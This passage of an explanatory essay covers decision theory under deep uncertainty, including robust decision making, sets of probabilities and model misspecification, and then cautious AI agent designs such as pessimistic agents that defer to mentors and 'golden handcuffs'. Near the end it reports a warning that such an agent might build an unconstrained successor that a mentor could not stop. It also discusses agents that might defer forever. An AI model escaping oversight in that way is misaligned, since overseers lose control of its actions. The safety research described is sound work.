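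The choice under minimax regret also depends on which other plans are available. Suppose someone proposes a plan C with outcomes of 130, 0 and −80. Its largest regret is 90, so the agent will not choose it. But C raises the best result in the good future to 130, which increases B's largest regret to 70 while A's stays at 60. Under this rule, the agent should now switch from B to A because of a plan it will reject. This is awkward for an agent that doubts its own lists, since it has probably overlooked some plans as well as some outcomes. As Greaves and MacAskill observed, discovering a new option doesn't change how expected utility ranks the old ones.

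Robust decision making can avoid regret by measuring how often a plan does well enough. An agent could also measure how often each plan is the best available, but Mogensen and Thorstad use a comparison with elections to give a reason for preferring "good enough". They treat each probability distribution the evidence allows as a voter. Suppose 60 per cent of the voters think a mix of taxes and subsidies is best and 40 per cent prefer a tax alone. If the mix comes in two versions, its supporters may split 30–30, and the tax will win. If voters can approve every policy they find satisfactory, most supporters of one mix will approve the other too, and the tax will lose. Someone still has to decide what counts as satisfactory, and Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance on this in the literature on the method.

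### Simple rules

Only an institution with money and time can run 1,200 simulations for each plan. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that in an uncertain world people often do better with simple rules, or heuristics, that by design leave out most of the available information. A person who has heard of only one of two tennis players, for example, can predict that the familiar one will win, and will be right surprisingly often.

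Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, set out three standard defences of such rules. People may be incapable of anything more complicated, the extra accuracy may not be worth the effort, and sometimes using more information makes a prediction worse. A highly capable agent could shrug off the first two, but the third has nothing to do with a shortage of brainpower. It follows from a formula in statistics:

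expected error = irreducible error + bias² + variance

Bias is a model's tendency to be wrong in the same direction every time. Variance is how much its predictions would change if it were fitted to a different sample of data. Suppose an elaborate model has a bias of 1 and a variance of 9, while a crude rule has a bias of 2 and a variance of 2. Expected squared error is the irreducible error plus the square of the bias plus the variance, so the elaborate model adds 1 + 9 = 10 to the irreducible error and the crude rule adds only 4 + 2 = 6. The elaborate model does worse because it fits accidents in its sample as well as real patterns, and a faster computer would not correct this because it would fit the same accidents.

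In a well-known case from investment, the crude rule is to divide the money equally among all the assets on offer, while the sophisticated method estimates each asset's returns and risks and calculates the best mix. In 2009 the economists Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal estimated that, with 25 assets, the standard sophisticated method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data before it outperformed the equal split. A precise Bayesian could reply that the method does badly because it treats its estimates as exact, and that a sensible prior would have produced a more cautious mix. But an agent that doesn't know which prior is sensible may still be better off with the equal split.

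Thorstad and Mogensen apply this reasoning to the far future. If it matters as much as some philosophers think, the distant effects of getting out of bed early could outweigh everything else about that decision, and nobody has any idea what those effects are. They separate the question of what to do from the question of how to decide, and think the second is often easier. Someone with a billion dollars to give away should gather a lot of evidence and build detailed models of the long-term effects. Someone with five hundred dollars should leave the choice to a better-informed organisation or do a hurried version of the same analysis, and someone lying in bed should think briefly about the day ahead and ignore the far future.

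These verdicts are sensible, but Thorstad and Mogensen mostly assume them and then explain them. One of their reasons for leaving out the very long-term effects of rising early is that nobody has ever observed any, so a model of them can't be tested. This reason is weak, because the simple rule can't be tested over that period either. For the same reason, *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?* doubts that success at small scales carries over to very large ones. In any case, a gene drive belongs in the same category as the billion dollars, so they would advise that agent to build a detailed model.

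### Keeping options open

An agent that distrusts its model can try to avoid doing anything it can't undo. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that this can benefit even an agent that maximises expected utility and has no special dislike of risk. If the agent may learn something useful before it has to act, keeping an option open has extra value, which economists call quasi-option value. An agent that plugs in its current best estimates and compares acting now with never acting will miss this value and be too quick to do things it can't undo.

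In the gene drive example, immediate release is worth 7.2 + 0.01*v*. Suppose that a year's trial on a remote island would show whether the drive does the foreseen kind of damage, and that the trial reduces value by 1, including the loss from malaria cases that immediate release would have prevented. Running the trial and then releasing the drive unless that damage appears is worth 0.90 × 10 + 0.01*v* − 1, or 8 + 0.01*v*. This is 0.8 better than immediate release, because the trial avoids an expected loss of 1.8 but reduces value by 1.

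The catch-all adds the same 0.01*v* to both plans, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The trial protects the agent only against harms that would show up on an island within a year. If it would also reveal the unlisted outcome, it would be worth much more. With *v* at −300, immediate release is worth 4.2, and a trial that lets the agent avoid both kinds of harm is worth 9 − 1 = 8. So an agent worried about outcomes it hasn't thought of should spend the time in ways that could reveal them, rather than simply wait.

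Delay can also close options. Malaria deaths during the trial can't be reversed, and some future plans might depend on starting early. For London's flood defences, though, the balance favours waiting. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* describes the Thames Estuary 2100 project, whose planners had to protect the city for a century although they couldn't predict from climate models how far the river would rise. They risked leaving the city exposed if they built the walls too low and wasting billions of pounds if they built them too high. They postponed choosing a successor to the Thames Barrier, and monitor the sea level to see when they will need one.

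All these calculations about the island trial used probabilities, so a precise Bayesian can accept them. In 1972 the operational researcher Jonathan Rosenhead and two colleagues proposed a version without probabilities, which Mogensen and Thorstad discuss. The agent lists the long-run plans that would be acceptable and scores each first step by the fraction of those plans it leaves open. If there are ten such plans, and releasing the drive leaves three open while waiting leaves nine, releasing scores 0.3 and waiting scores 0.9.

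### Robustness without forecasts

Even Rosenhead's score requires somebody to list the acceptable plans. Lehman and colleagues point to evolution as a process that produces robust results without such a list. For example, zebra mussels evolved without any forecast of conditions in North America, yet when ships carried them from Europe to the Great Lakes in ballast tanks in the 1980s, they spread so fast that they clogged water pipes.

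Lehman and colleagues attribute this kind of success to a process they call diversify-and-filter. Evolution keeps producing different kinds of organism, each in effect a bet on the future, and those that can't cope die out. Each new kind also changes the environment of others, which creates problems that none of them has faced before. Most machine learning instead uses what the paper calls anticipate-and-train. Engineers collect problems, add whatever variations they can think of, train a single system on them, and then release it into a world that keeps changing. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the usual mathematics assumes that this world will be the same as the one in training. Lehman and colleagues suspect that training hard on the anticipated problems can make a system worse at handling others. They want researchers to borrow from evolution, for instance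 by maintaining many different systems and testing them on new problems as these arise.

Evolution looks more reliable than it is if one counts only the survivors. Nearly all the species that have ever lived are extinct, and many animals that arrive on a new continent never establish themselves there. The process works because the failures don't destroy everything else. A company can imitate it by trying twenty products and dropping eighteen, but an agent with one gene drive can't, because a successful release leaves no unaffected mosquitoes to fall back on. For an AI system, the argument is a criticism of the assumptions behind its training, so greater capability doesn't directly answer it. But a system that generalised well enough to new situations would need the remedy less.

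### Outcomes missing from the scenarios

The obvious objection to robust decision making is that it also relies on a limited list of scenarios. The 1,200 Colorado futures differ in river flow and starting levels, so none of them includes an earthquake that damages a dam. The conservationist could have simulated her moth in a thousand climates, but she would still have modelled it as eating only prickly pear.

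Minimax regret doesn't avoid this problem either. If the agent considers only the two listed outcomes of the gene drive, the largest regret is 20 for release and 10 for waiting, so it should wait. If it adds the catch-all and thinks *v* could be anything from −30 to +50, the largest regret is 30 for release and 50 for waiting, so it should release. The agent doesn't need a probability for the catch-all to apply the rule, but it does need limits on how good or bad the catch-all could be. If *v* has no limits in either direction, neither option has a largest regret, and the rule can't rank them.

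One reply from defenders of the method is that repeating the loop makes the list longer, because the people involved keep proposing new plans and futures. Lempert and his colleagues have always said that nobody can identify every relevant factor at the start. Repeating it helps with anything that more thought or a wider range of participants would uncover. For some surprises, a better reply is that a warning sign like the 11.9 million acre-feet applies whatever causes the low flow. If a feature of the climate that nobody modelled dries out the river, the Supply Driven plan will be in trouble at about the same point. This doesn't cover the earthquake, which could threaten the plan without changing the flow.

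Mogensen and Thorstad mention the argument that a plan that does well in many listed futures will probably cope with unlisted ones, but they aren't sure they accept it. The argument is plausible when the surprises resemble what the analysts have already tested. For example, a reservoir plan with spare water in 1,000 droughts will probably cope with one more. But good results for the moth in a thousand climates would have been no evidence about its diet.

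### Probabilities by the back door

The other main objection is that choosing the scenarios brings back the probabilities the method was supposed to avoid. Suppose one plan meets its goal in 900 of 1,200 futures and another in 800. If the analysts add 400 dry futures in which only the second plan succeeds, the first scores 56 per cent and the second 75 per cent, so the ranking reverses although nothing about the river or the plans has changed. Counting every future equally ranks the plans as if each future had the same probability, which Rosenhead and his colleagues acknowledged about their own score. The Bureau of Reclamation says its percentages are for comparing plans and are not the chances of success, but the comparison also depends on the mix of futures.

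Minimax regret avoids counting because it uses only each plan's worst-case regret, but someone still has to decide which cases to include. If the earlier table also had a future in which plan A yields 0 and plan B loses 200, the rule would switch to A. If the analysts leave that future out because it is too far-fetched, they are treating its probability as zero.

Mogensen and Thorstad partly defend the version of the method that tests plans against many probability distributions rather than many futures. On some accounts of belief, the agent's uncertain state of mind is the whole set of distributions, and none of them is the true one. Saying that a plan does well on most of them is then not a claim about how likely it is to succeed. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't confident that this defence will persuade people. It also doesn't help when analysts count futures, because exactly one future will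 happen.

A more practical defence is that the agent can use the method to find out which probability matters. Robalino and Lempert mapped how their ranking of the policies changed with the probabilities of severe climate damage and unusual economic behaviour. The combined policy ranked first when both probabilities were moderate or high, so a government could choose it without settling on exact figures. In the gene-drive example, with the catch-all's probability fixed at 0.01, the agent only has to decide whether *v* is above or below −720. That is easier than estimating *v*, although an agent with no idea what the catch-all contains may be unable to do even that.

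*General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* defends a weaker version of the second view. It accepts that the right choice may be the one with the highest expected utility, but recommends that institutions use robust methods to find it, because calculating expected utilities directly may take too many resources or rely on models that fit the available data too closely. This version is advice about procedure, which a precise Bayesian could follow. But such advice needs a record of success, and Mogensen and Thorstad point out that nobody has yet seen the long-run results of policies chosen in this way. For example, the Colorado's managers simulated 34 years, but they expect to revise their new rules after 2028, when they will have seen two of those years.

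## The view that beliefs should be sets of probabilities

The third view keeps probabilities but does not require the agent to settle on one. If the agent's evidence about the gene drive fits catch-all probabilities of 0.001 and 0.05 equally well, the agent keeps both figures and everything in between. Analysts can use such a set as a tool in robust decision making, but on this view the set is the agent's belief. The view's defenders think that more intelligence would not narrow the set to a single distribution unless it also led to better evidence.

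### Ellsberg's urn

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player bets on the color of one ball drawn at random. The player first chooses between winning $100 if the ball is red and winning $100 if it is black. The player then chooses between winning $100 if it is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow.

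Many people prefer red to black in the first choice and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" in the second. No probabilities fit both preferences. The first implies that red is more likely than black, while the second implies the reverse, because yellow counts equally on both sides. These preferences violate Savage's axiom that an agent should ignore any state in which two acts have the same outcome.

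Rules that don't use probabilities can't explain the pattern either. All four bets have the same worst result, and minimax regret treats the two choices alike. Ellsberg also found that many people kept their preferences after he pointed out the conflict with the axioms, and he reported that Savage was one of them.

The popular bets are the ones with known odds. If $100 has a utility of 6 and nothing has a utility of 0, the expected utility is exactly 2 for betting on red and between 0 and 4 for betting on black. It is exactly 4 for black or yellow and between 2 and 6 for red or yellow. A player who focuses on the low end of each range will choose as most people do.

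That explains the choices but doesn't show that they are wise. Some economists suspect that people avoid unknown odds because, in real life, anyone offering such a bet probably knows something they don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) also cites experiments in which the pattern was less common than its reputation suggests. The case for using sets of probabilities therefore has to rest on what the evidence supports.

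### When evidence is thin

Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses, and another, which may be heavily biased, has never been tossed. A precise Bayesian who sees no reason to favour either side gives heads a probability of one half for both coins. An agent who uses a set of probabilities can give the tested coin a narrow range around one half and the untested coin the full range from 0 to 1. The precise Bayesian does still distinguish the coins, because a few more tosses would change the estimate for the untested coin far more, but this gives the Bayesian no reason to prefer a bet on the tested coin now.

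Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives an example that lacks the symmetry of a coin's two sides. A stranger pulls three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is hard to see why 54 per cent would be a better estimate than 18 per cent of the chance that the next item is toothpaste, and a faster computer wouldn't help. Elga presents this as the natural case for representing beliefs as sets of probabilities, then argues against that view.

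If an agent spreads its belief evenly over the possibilities, the result depends on how it describes them, so this does not solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the time that ice spends in a cloud and the rate at which it falls, which are inversely related. Suppose the time is between 1 and 2 hours. If the agent spreads its belief evenly over times, the probability that the time is less than an hour and a half is 1/2. If it spreads its belief evenly over rates, the probability is 2/3. An agent whose beliefs are a set of probabilities can keep both distributions.

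Sets also arise when an agent has precise probabilities for two events but doesn't know how the events are connected. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.6 to the gene drive spreading to a second species of mosquito, and 0.7 to a hard winter for the birds that eat that species. The probability of both could be as low as 0.3, if the events overlap as little as possible, or as high as 0.6, if the drive spreads only when the winter is hard. If the agent chose a single figure, it would be assuming a connection for which it has no evidence.

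### Three rules for choosing

An act has an expected utility under each distribution in the set. The lowest is the act's lower expected utility and the highest is its upper expected utility. When new evidence arrives, the agent updates every distribution in the usual way. If different acts have the highest expected utility under different distributions, the agent needs a further rule to choose an act.

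- **Maximin expected utility**, for which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms in 1989, picks the act with the highest lower expected utility.
- **Maximality** allows an act unless some single alternative has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set.
- **E-admissibility**, which the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed, allows an act only if at least one distribution in the set ranks it first, or tied for first, among all the options. Levi added further conditions for choosing among the acts that pass this test.

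The urn example can show how all three differ. Suppose the player can bet on black, bet on yellow, or take a sure payment with a utility of 1.5.

| Option | Lower expected utility | Upper expected utility | Maximin | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on black | 0 | 4 | Rejects | Allows | Allows |
| Bet on yellow | 0 | 4 | Rejects | Allows | Allows |
| Sure payment | 1.5 | 1.5 | Picks | Allows | Rejects |

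The expected utilities of the two bets always add up to 4, so at least one is worth 2 or more. The sure payment is therefore never the best option, and E-admissibility rejects it. Maximality allows it because neither bet beats it under every distribution. For example, betting on black is worth 0 if the urn has no black balls.

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, treats this as the main fault of maximality but still finds the rule plausible. The rule is attractive because it doesn't create a preference where the distributions disagree. When there are only two options, maximality and E-admissibility always allow the same acts, so for the gene-drive choice it is enough to consider maximality and maximin.

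### Adding the unmodelled part

An agent can use a set to allow for outcomes its model leaves out. It starts with the distribution *p* that its model supports, and mixes in any other distribution *q* with a small weight ε (epsilon). The set then contains every distribution of the form

(1 − ε) × *p* + ε × *q*

Statisticians call this epsilon-contamination. The lower expected utility of an act is (1 − ε) times its expected utility under the model, plus ε times the value of its worst possible outcome. Ellsberg had already proposed a similar rule for his urn, mixing the player's best estimate with the worst distribution that still seemed reasonable. With a weight of one quarter on the best estimate, the bet on red scores 2 and the bet on black scores 0.5, while the bet on red or yellow scores 2.5 and the bet on black or yellow scores 4. These scores match the common preferences for red over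 black and for black or yellow over red or yellow.

For the gene drive, the model contains only the two listed outcomes. Keeping their probabilities in the ten-to-one ratio gives release an expected utility of (10 × 10 − 20) / 11, or about 7.27. If the catch-all can have any probability up to 0.05 and any value from −500 to +500, the expected utility of release ranges from 0.95 × 7.27 − 25, or about −18.1, to 0.95 × 7.27 + 25, or about +31.9. Waiting is worth 0, so the agent should wait under maximin. Maximality does not rank the options, because release has the higher expected utility under some distributions and waiting has the higher under others.

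The maximin result depends on treating waiting as safe. Suppose waiting also has a catch-all with a probability of up to 0.05 and a value between −500 and +500, and is otherwise worth 0. Its lower expected utility is then −25, below release's −18.1, so maximin switches to release. Maximality still ranks neither option above the other, provided the two catch-alls can vary independently. Ellsberg noticed that his rule would often favour the status quo, because people feel they know the odds of carrying on as before. He added that this confidence may come from overlooking some dangers.

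### Elga's two bets

Elga's argument against sets uses two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. The agent cares only about money, knows that it will be offered A and then B, and won't learn anything about the weather in between. If it takes both bets, it is sure to gain $5.

Suppose the agent's probabilities for rain run from 10 to 80 per cent. Bet A is then worth between −$5 and +$12.50, and bet B between −$7.50 and +$10. Each bet on its own may be better or worse than nothing, so maximality lets the agent refuse A and then B, even though accepting both would have guaranteed $5. Elga thinks that no perfectly rational agent would refuse both, and that no good rule for choosing with sets of probabilities would prevent it.

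One such rule is to bet according to the midpoint of the range, 45 per cent. But if the evidence can't justify a precise belief, it would be odd for it to justify a precise price for every bet. Alternatively, refusing A could narrow the agent's range to between 60 and 80 per cent, so that it would accept B. The agent would then become more confident of rain because it refused a bet, without learning anything about the weather.

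A more promising reply is that the agent should make a plan at the start, when it can see that taking both bets beats refusing both under every distribution. Maximality applied to whole plans then rules out refusing both. Elga objects that an agent that has already refused A faces the same payoffs from B as one that was never offered A. If both agents care only about money, he argues, they can't be rationally required to choose differently. This is the same dispute as the one about money pumps, and a defender of sets can give the same reply.

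An agent using maximin needs no such plan. If it refuses A, it will also refuse B, whose lowest expected utility is −$7.50, and end up with nothing. If it accepts A, it will also accept B, because a certain $5 is better than A alone. It can foresee this, so it accepts both. Elga conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that maximin escapes his argument, though he noted that it can require an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

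Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reject the argument more broadly because they think its assumptions are too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that sets could correctly describe an agent's beliefs even if there were no good rule for deciding with them. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, still relies on the argument to dismiss the case for suspending judgment about which acts are impartially best. After Elga's concession, the argument can't rule out sets without a separate reason for rejecting maximin.

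### Learning that widens the set

The problem with information comes from dilation, in which new evidence widens an agent's range of probabilities. The philosopher Roger White illustrates it with a painted coin. He takes a claim the agent knows nothing about and writes the claim and its denial on opposite sides of a fair coin, with whichever is true on the heads side. He paints the coin so that the agent can't tell heads from tails, then tosses it, and it lands with the claim face up.

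Before the toss, every distribution in the agent's set gave heads a probability of one half. The agent now knows that the coin landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. Each distribution must therefore give heads the same probability as the claim, so one that gives the claim 0.9 must give heads 0.9. Since the agent's probabilities for the claim run from 0 to 1, its probabilities for heads now do too. The same would have happened if the denial had landed face up, so the agent knew in advance that looking would widen its range of probabilities for heads.

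This is less paradoxical than it sounds, because each distribution has been correctly updated on the evidence. The evidence is irrelevant to heads only under a distribution that gives the claim a probability of exactly one half. The two possible results also leave the agent in different states, even though the range of probabilities for heads is the same. The distribution that gives heads 0.9 after the agent sees the claim would have given it 0.1 if the agent had seen the denial.

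The effect on choices is harder to accept. Suppose the agent is offered a bet on the toss that wins 12 for heads and loses 10 for tails. If it decides before looking, the bet has an expected utility of 1 and it accepts. If it looks first, its lowest expected utility falls to −10 and, under maximin, it refuses. It can foresee this, so it would pay anything up to 1 not to look. A precise Bayesian never has a reason to avoid free information in a problem like this. In the gene-drive case, an agent using maximin might turn down a free island trial if it couldn't tell in advance which way the results would point.

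### Where the set ends

The range for the gene drive runs from −18.1 to +31.9 only because the catch-all's probability is capped at 0.05 and its value is limited to between −500 and +500. Critics object that if thin evidence can't justify one number, it can't justify these limits either.

The agent can't avoid choosing limits for its set by allowing every probability from 0 to 1. Suppose it does this for the hypothesis that the drive will spread to bees, and then finds evidence that is ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. A probability of 0.01 rises to about 0.09, and one of 0.5 rises to about 0.91. But the set also includes starting probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that the updated range still covers everything in between, however much evidence of this kind arrives. Philosophers call this belief inertia. The statistician Peter Walley recommended sets that are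 nearly this wide but leave out the extremes, so somebody still has to decide where the extremes begin.

Mogensen mentions that probability distributions could belong to the set to a greater or lesser degree. This describes vague evidence better than a sharp cut-off does, but when choosing, the agent still has to decide how much weight to give distributions that only partly belong to the set.

Small changes to the limits can change the choice, which is about as fragile as it was for the precise Bayesian. With values down to −500, maximin switches from waiting to releasing when the cap on the catch-all's probability falls below about 0.014. At a cap of 0.01, the figure in the original table, the lowest expected utility of releasing is 2.2, and releasing beats waiting under maximality as well. At 0.02 the lowest expected utility is about −2.9, so maximin favours waiting and maximality ranks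 neither option above the other. A defender of sets can at least say that an agent unable to tell 0.01 from 0.02 should use the wider set and admit that it has no ranking, though using maximin obscures this because the rule still selects an option.

### When every model may be wrong

However wide the set is, the truth may lie outside it. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, consider an agent, such as a government with several climate models, that has good reasons for each model but suspects that none is correct. The agent also considers distributions with no scientific basis, and takes them less seriously the further they are from its models. It scores each act by

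the lowest value, over all distributions *p*, of [EU(*a*) under *p* + λ × distance from *p* to the nearest model]

where λ (lambda) measures how far the agent trusts its models. A distant distribution adds a large penalty to the total, so it is less likely to produce the lowest value. The agent then chooses the act with the highest score.

For the gene drive, we can use the single model with two listed outcomes and measure distance by relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The score for release is 6.9 when λ is 100, 4.5 when λ is 20, and just below 0 when λ is 10, so at 10 the agent should wait. When λ is 20, the lowest total comes from a distribution that gives the foreseen damage a probability of about 31 per cent instead of 9. Under that distribution, release has an expected utility of 0.7, and the penalty adds 3.8. The agent no longer needs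 a sharp boundary for its set of probabilities, but it does need a value for λ.

If λ is infinite, only the models in the agent's set count, and the rule becomes maximin expected utility. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues therefore consider maximin suitable for an agent that either believes the true model is in its set or doesn't worry that it may not be. They also connect maximin with unanimity rules like maximality by giving the agent two rankings. The first contains only the comparisons on which all its models agree, and may be incomplete. The second guides its actions and must be complete, so where the models disagree about an uncertain act and a sure one, the agent cautiously prefers the sure one. An agent could therefore leave release and waiting unranked in the first ranking and still wait, although waiting is a sure thing only in the simplified table. The paper also develops less cautious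 versions, including one in which the agent assigns probabilities to its models.

This approach protects the agent against wrong probabilities for outcomes its models include, but not against outcomes they omit. One of the paper's axioms makes the penalty infinite for any distribution that gives some probability to an event all the models rule out. If the gene-drive model has no catch-all, the score at λ = 20 is 4.5 whether an unlisted outcome would be worth −500 or −500 million. Adding a catch-all worth −500 with a probability of one in a million lowers the score to about −224, but barely changes ordinary expected utility. An agent could drop the axiom, but it would then have to decide how far from its models to place an outcome none of them describes.

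## Agent designs that assume the worst about what they have not modelled

A capable agent can compare far more options than a person can, which makes errors in its model more harmful. Suppose it has 100 options, all worth 0, and estimates each with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average, so an agent that picks that option expects about 2.5 and gets 0. With 1,000 options it would expect about 3.2, and with a million about 4.9.

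This is the optimiser's curse, which James Smith and Robert Winkler described in 2006. *Valuing Winners* (2026) extends their work to experiments that test several treatments and adopt the one that looks best. An agent that knows the size of its errors can correct for them. If the true values average 0 and vary as much as the errors do, it should halve every estimate. Its expectations will then be right on average, but it will still choose the same option, because halving them all doesn't change their order.

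Omitted outcomes are harder to correct for, because the agent doesn't know how large they are or which options they affect. Suppose an agent has 100 plans, and 99 of them are worth 0. The other takes a shortcut that gains 3 in the agent's model but causes a harm of 50 that the model leaves out. An agent that picked a plan at random would cause the harm one time in a hundred, while an agent that chooses the plan its model rates highest will cause it every time.

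Some computer scientists have therefore designed agents that assume the worst about whatever they can't predict. Most of these designs are mathematical idealisations like AIXI, useful for finding out what an agent could guarantee by being cautious and what it would give up.

### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent for situations in which its designers can't list all the outcomes it should avoid. The agent has a set of world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards (between 0 and 1) that would follow any action. It updates the models' weights by Bayes' rule, then selects models in order of weight, highest first, until their combined weight exceeds a threshold β. It follows the plan whose lowest expected reward across the selected models is highest. This is maximin expected utility, applied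 to a set of models that the agent selects according to its own beliefs.

Suppose three models have weights of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. A bold plan has expected rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0 under them, while a cautious plan has 0.5 under all three. With β at 0.95, the agent considers only the first two models, so the bold plan scores 0.8 and the agent chooses it. With β at 0.98, the agent must also consider the third model, so the bold plan's score drops to 0 and the agent chooses the cautious plan. An agent that maximised ordinary expected reward would value the bold plan at about 0.87 and choose it in either case.

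On its own, a pessimistic agent would rarely try anything new. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor, a human or a policy already known to be safe, who can choose actions for it. At each step the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor according to its current beliefs, and uses them to calculate the reward the mentor would earn. The agent defers to the mentor if this reward exceeds its own worst-case figure by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case figure is 0.

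Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy will in the long run be at least as good as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring to the mentor will fall towards 0. Both results require the true environment to be among the agent's models, the mentor's actual policy to be among the policies the agent considers, and the agent's rewards to stay above some positive minimum. The proofs put no limit on how long this takes.

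Their safety theorem covers events that have never happened, such as the opening of a particular valve. The agent's models include one that matches the true world until the valve opens, after which every reward is 0. While the valve stays shut, this model and the true one make the same predictions, so no evidence can favour either. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps this model among those it considers. Opening the valve then has a worst-case reward of 0, so the agent does something else or defers, even if its designers don't know the valve exists.

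The theorem applies to any event that a program can recognise within certain limits of time and memory, provided that the agent's models include every environment that programs can simulate within related limits. The probability that the agent is never the first to cause the event is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (*c* × *w*)

where *w* is the weight the agent initially gives to the true model, and *c* is the copy's initial weight as a fraction of *w*. If *w* is 1/100 and *c* is 1/1,000, a 99 per cent guarantee requires a β of 0.9999999. A period in which the mentor takes every action can raise *w* considerably, and with *w* at one half, a β of 0.999995 is enough. But *c* is smaller for events that take longer to describe. To set β, the designers need some idea of how complicated an unlisted catastrophe might be, which is hard to know about something they haven't thought of.

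The guarantee also covers only the final step. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and another that earns 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing the better action more than half the time. An observer will eventually be 99 per cent sure the coin is biased, which would probably never have happened if the mentor had acted alone. This doesn't contradict the safety theorem, because if the agent is sufficiently pessimistic, the mentor will almost always be the one who takes the action that makes the observer 99 per cent sure. A mentor therefore has to be safe in situations the agent has led it into, as well as in those it would have reached by itself.

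Cohen worried about how useful the agent would be. In a forum post about the design, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen wrote that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started to act, and that one pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than a human. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, went further in a comment, saying that such an agent might always defer. The theorem about deferring rules that out in the limit, but an agent that deferred for its first billion years would still satisfy the theorem.

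Other designs face the same difficulty. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, judge an agent by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. A 99.9 per cent chance in each round leaves only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 rounds. They prove that, in general, any algorithm must either keep asking a mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent could learn if mistakes weren't catastrophic, the agent can ask less and less often and still become nearly as safe as the mentor.

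### Golden handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get similar caution from an agent that maximises ordinary expected value. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −*L*, where *L* is a large number. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it can gain little by trying something new but, under its prior, could lose a great deal. If the expected value of its best plan falls to −1, a mentor takes over. With *L* at 999, a 1 in 500 chance of getting −999 forever triggers this even if the agent would otherwise always earn 1, since 0.998 × 1 − 0.002 × 999 = −1.

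This agent is a precise Bayesian, and *L* plays much the same role as *v* in the gene-drive example. The designers decide how bad an unprecedented event could be, and the universal prior gives its probability.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent will never cause an event before a mentor does if *L* is at least 2^(*K* + *C*), where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and *C* is a constant. They also improve on the 2020 design by showing how fast the agent learns. Over *T* steps, the number of steps on which it does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows at most slightly faster than *T*^(2/3).

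For complicated events, this guarantee requires a very large *L*. Each extra bit in an event's description doubles the required *L*, so an event that takes 1,000 bits to describe needs an *L* of more than 10^300. Ebtekar and Cohen prove a limit on how many times, on average, the agent hands over to a mentor for safety, but that limit grows in proportion to *L*. With *L* above 10^300, the limit is too high to rule out an agent that defers for longer than the universe has existed.

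The agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. If a result would take more skill than any mentor has, and a short program can recognise it, a large *L* will stop the agent from ever achieving it. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the same constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

Both of these designs assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) consider this unrealistic for an agent in the physical world, because the world is far more complex than the agent.

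Other agents make the problem worse. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) imagine two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may have to be more complicated than anything in it. If Alice's strategy is in the class, Bob's may have to be outside it, in which case Alice faces an opponent she has ruled out.

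Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel have been developing since 2020, weakens the assumption by letting a hypothesis describe only part of the world. For example, a household robot might have good probabilities for how cups and plates move, but only a set of probability distributions for what people will do. Any distribution in the set could be the true one at each step, and which one it is can depend on what the robot has done before. One of the robot's hypotheses must still be true, but it doesn't have to be complete.

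*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that works like a pair of slot machines. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile process sets the exact probabilities anew each round. An infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second machine, because this guarantees an average of at least 0.4 per round. It will not switch even if the first machine has been paying more, since the process could lower that machine's probability after the switch.

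This agent has nothing to learn, because it has only one hypothesis. Suppose it also considers the hypothesis that the first machine always pays with probability at least 0.6. It can start with the first machine and stay there while the payments average about 0.6 or more. If they fall clearly below that, the agent rejects the new hypothesis and moves to the second machine. It never needs a hypothesis about how the process picks the probabilities.

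The agent's regret over *T* rounds is

*T* × *V* − (expected total reward)

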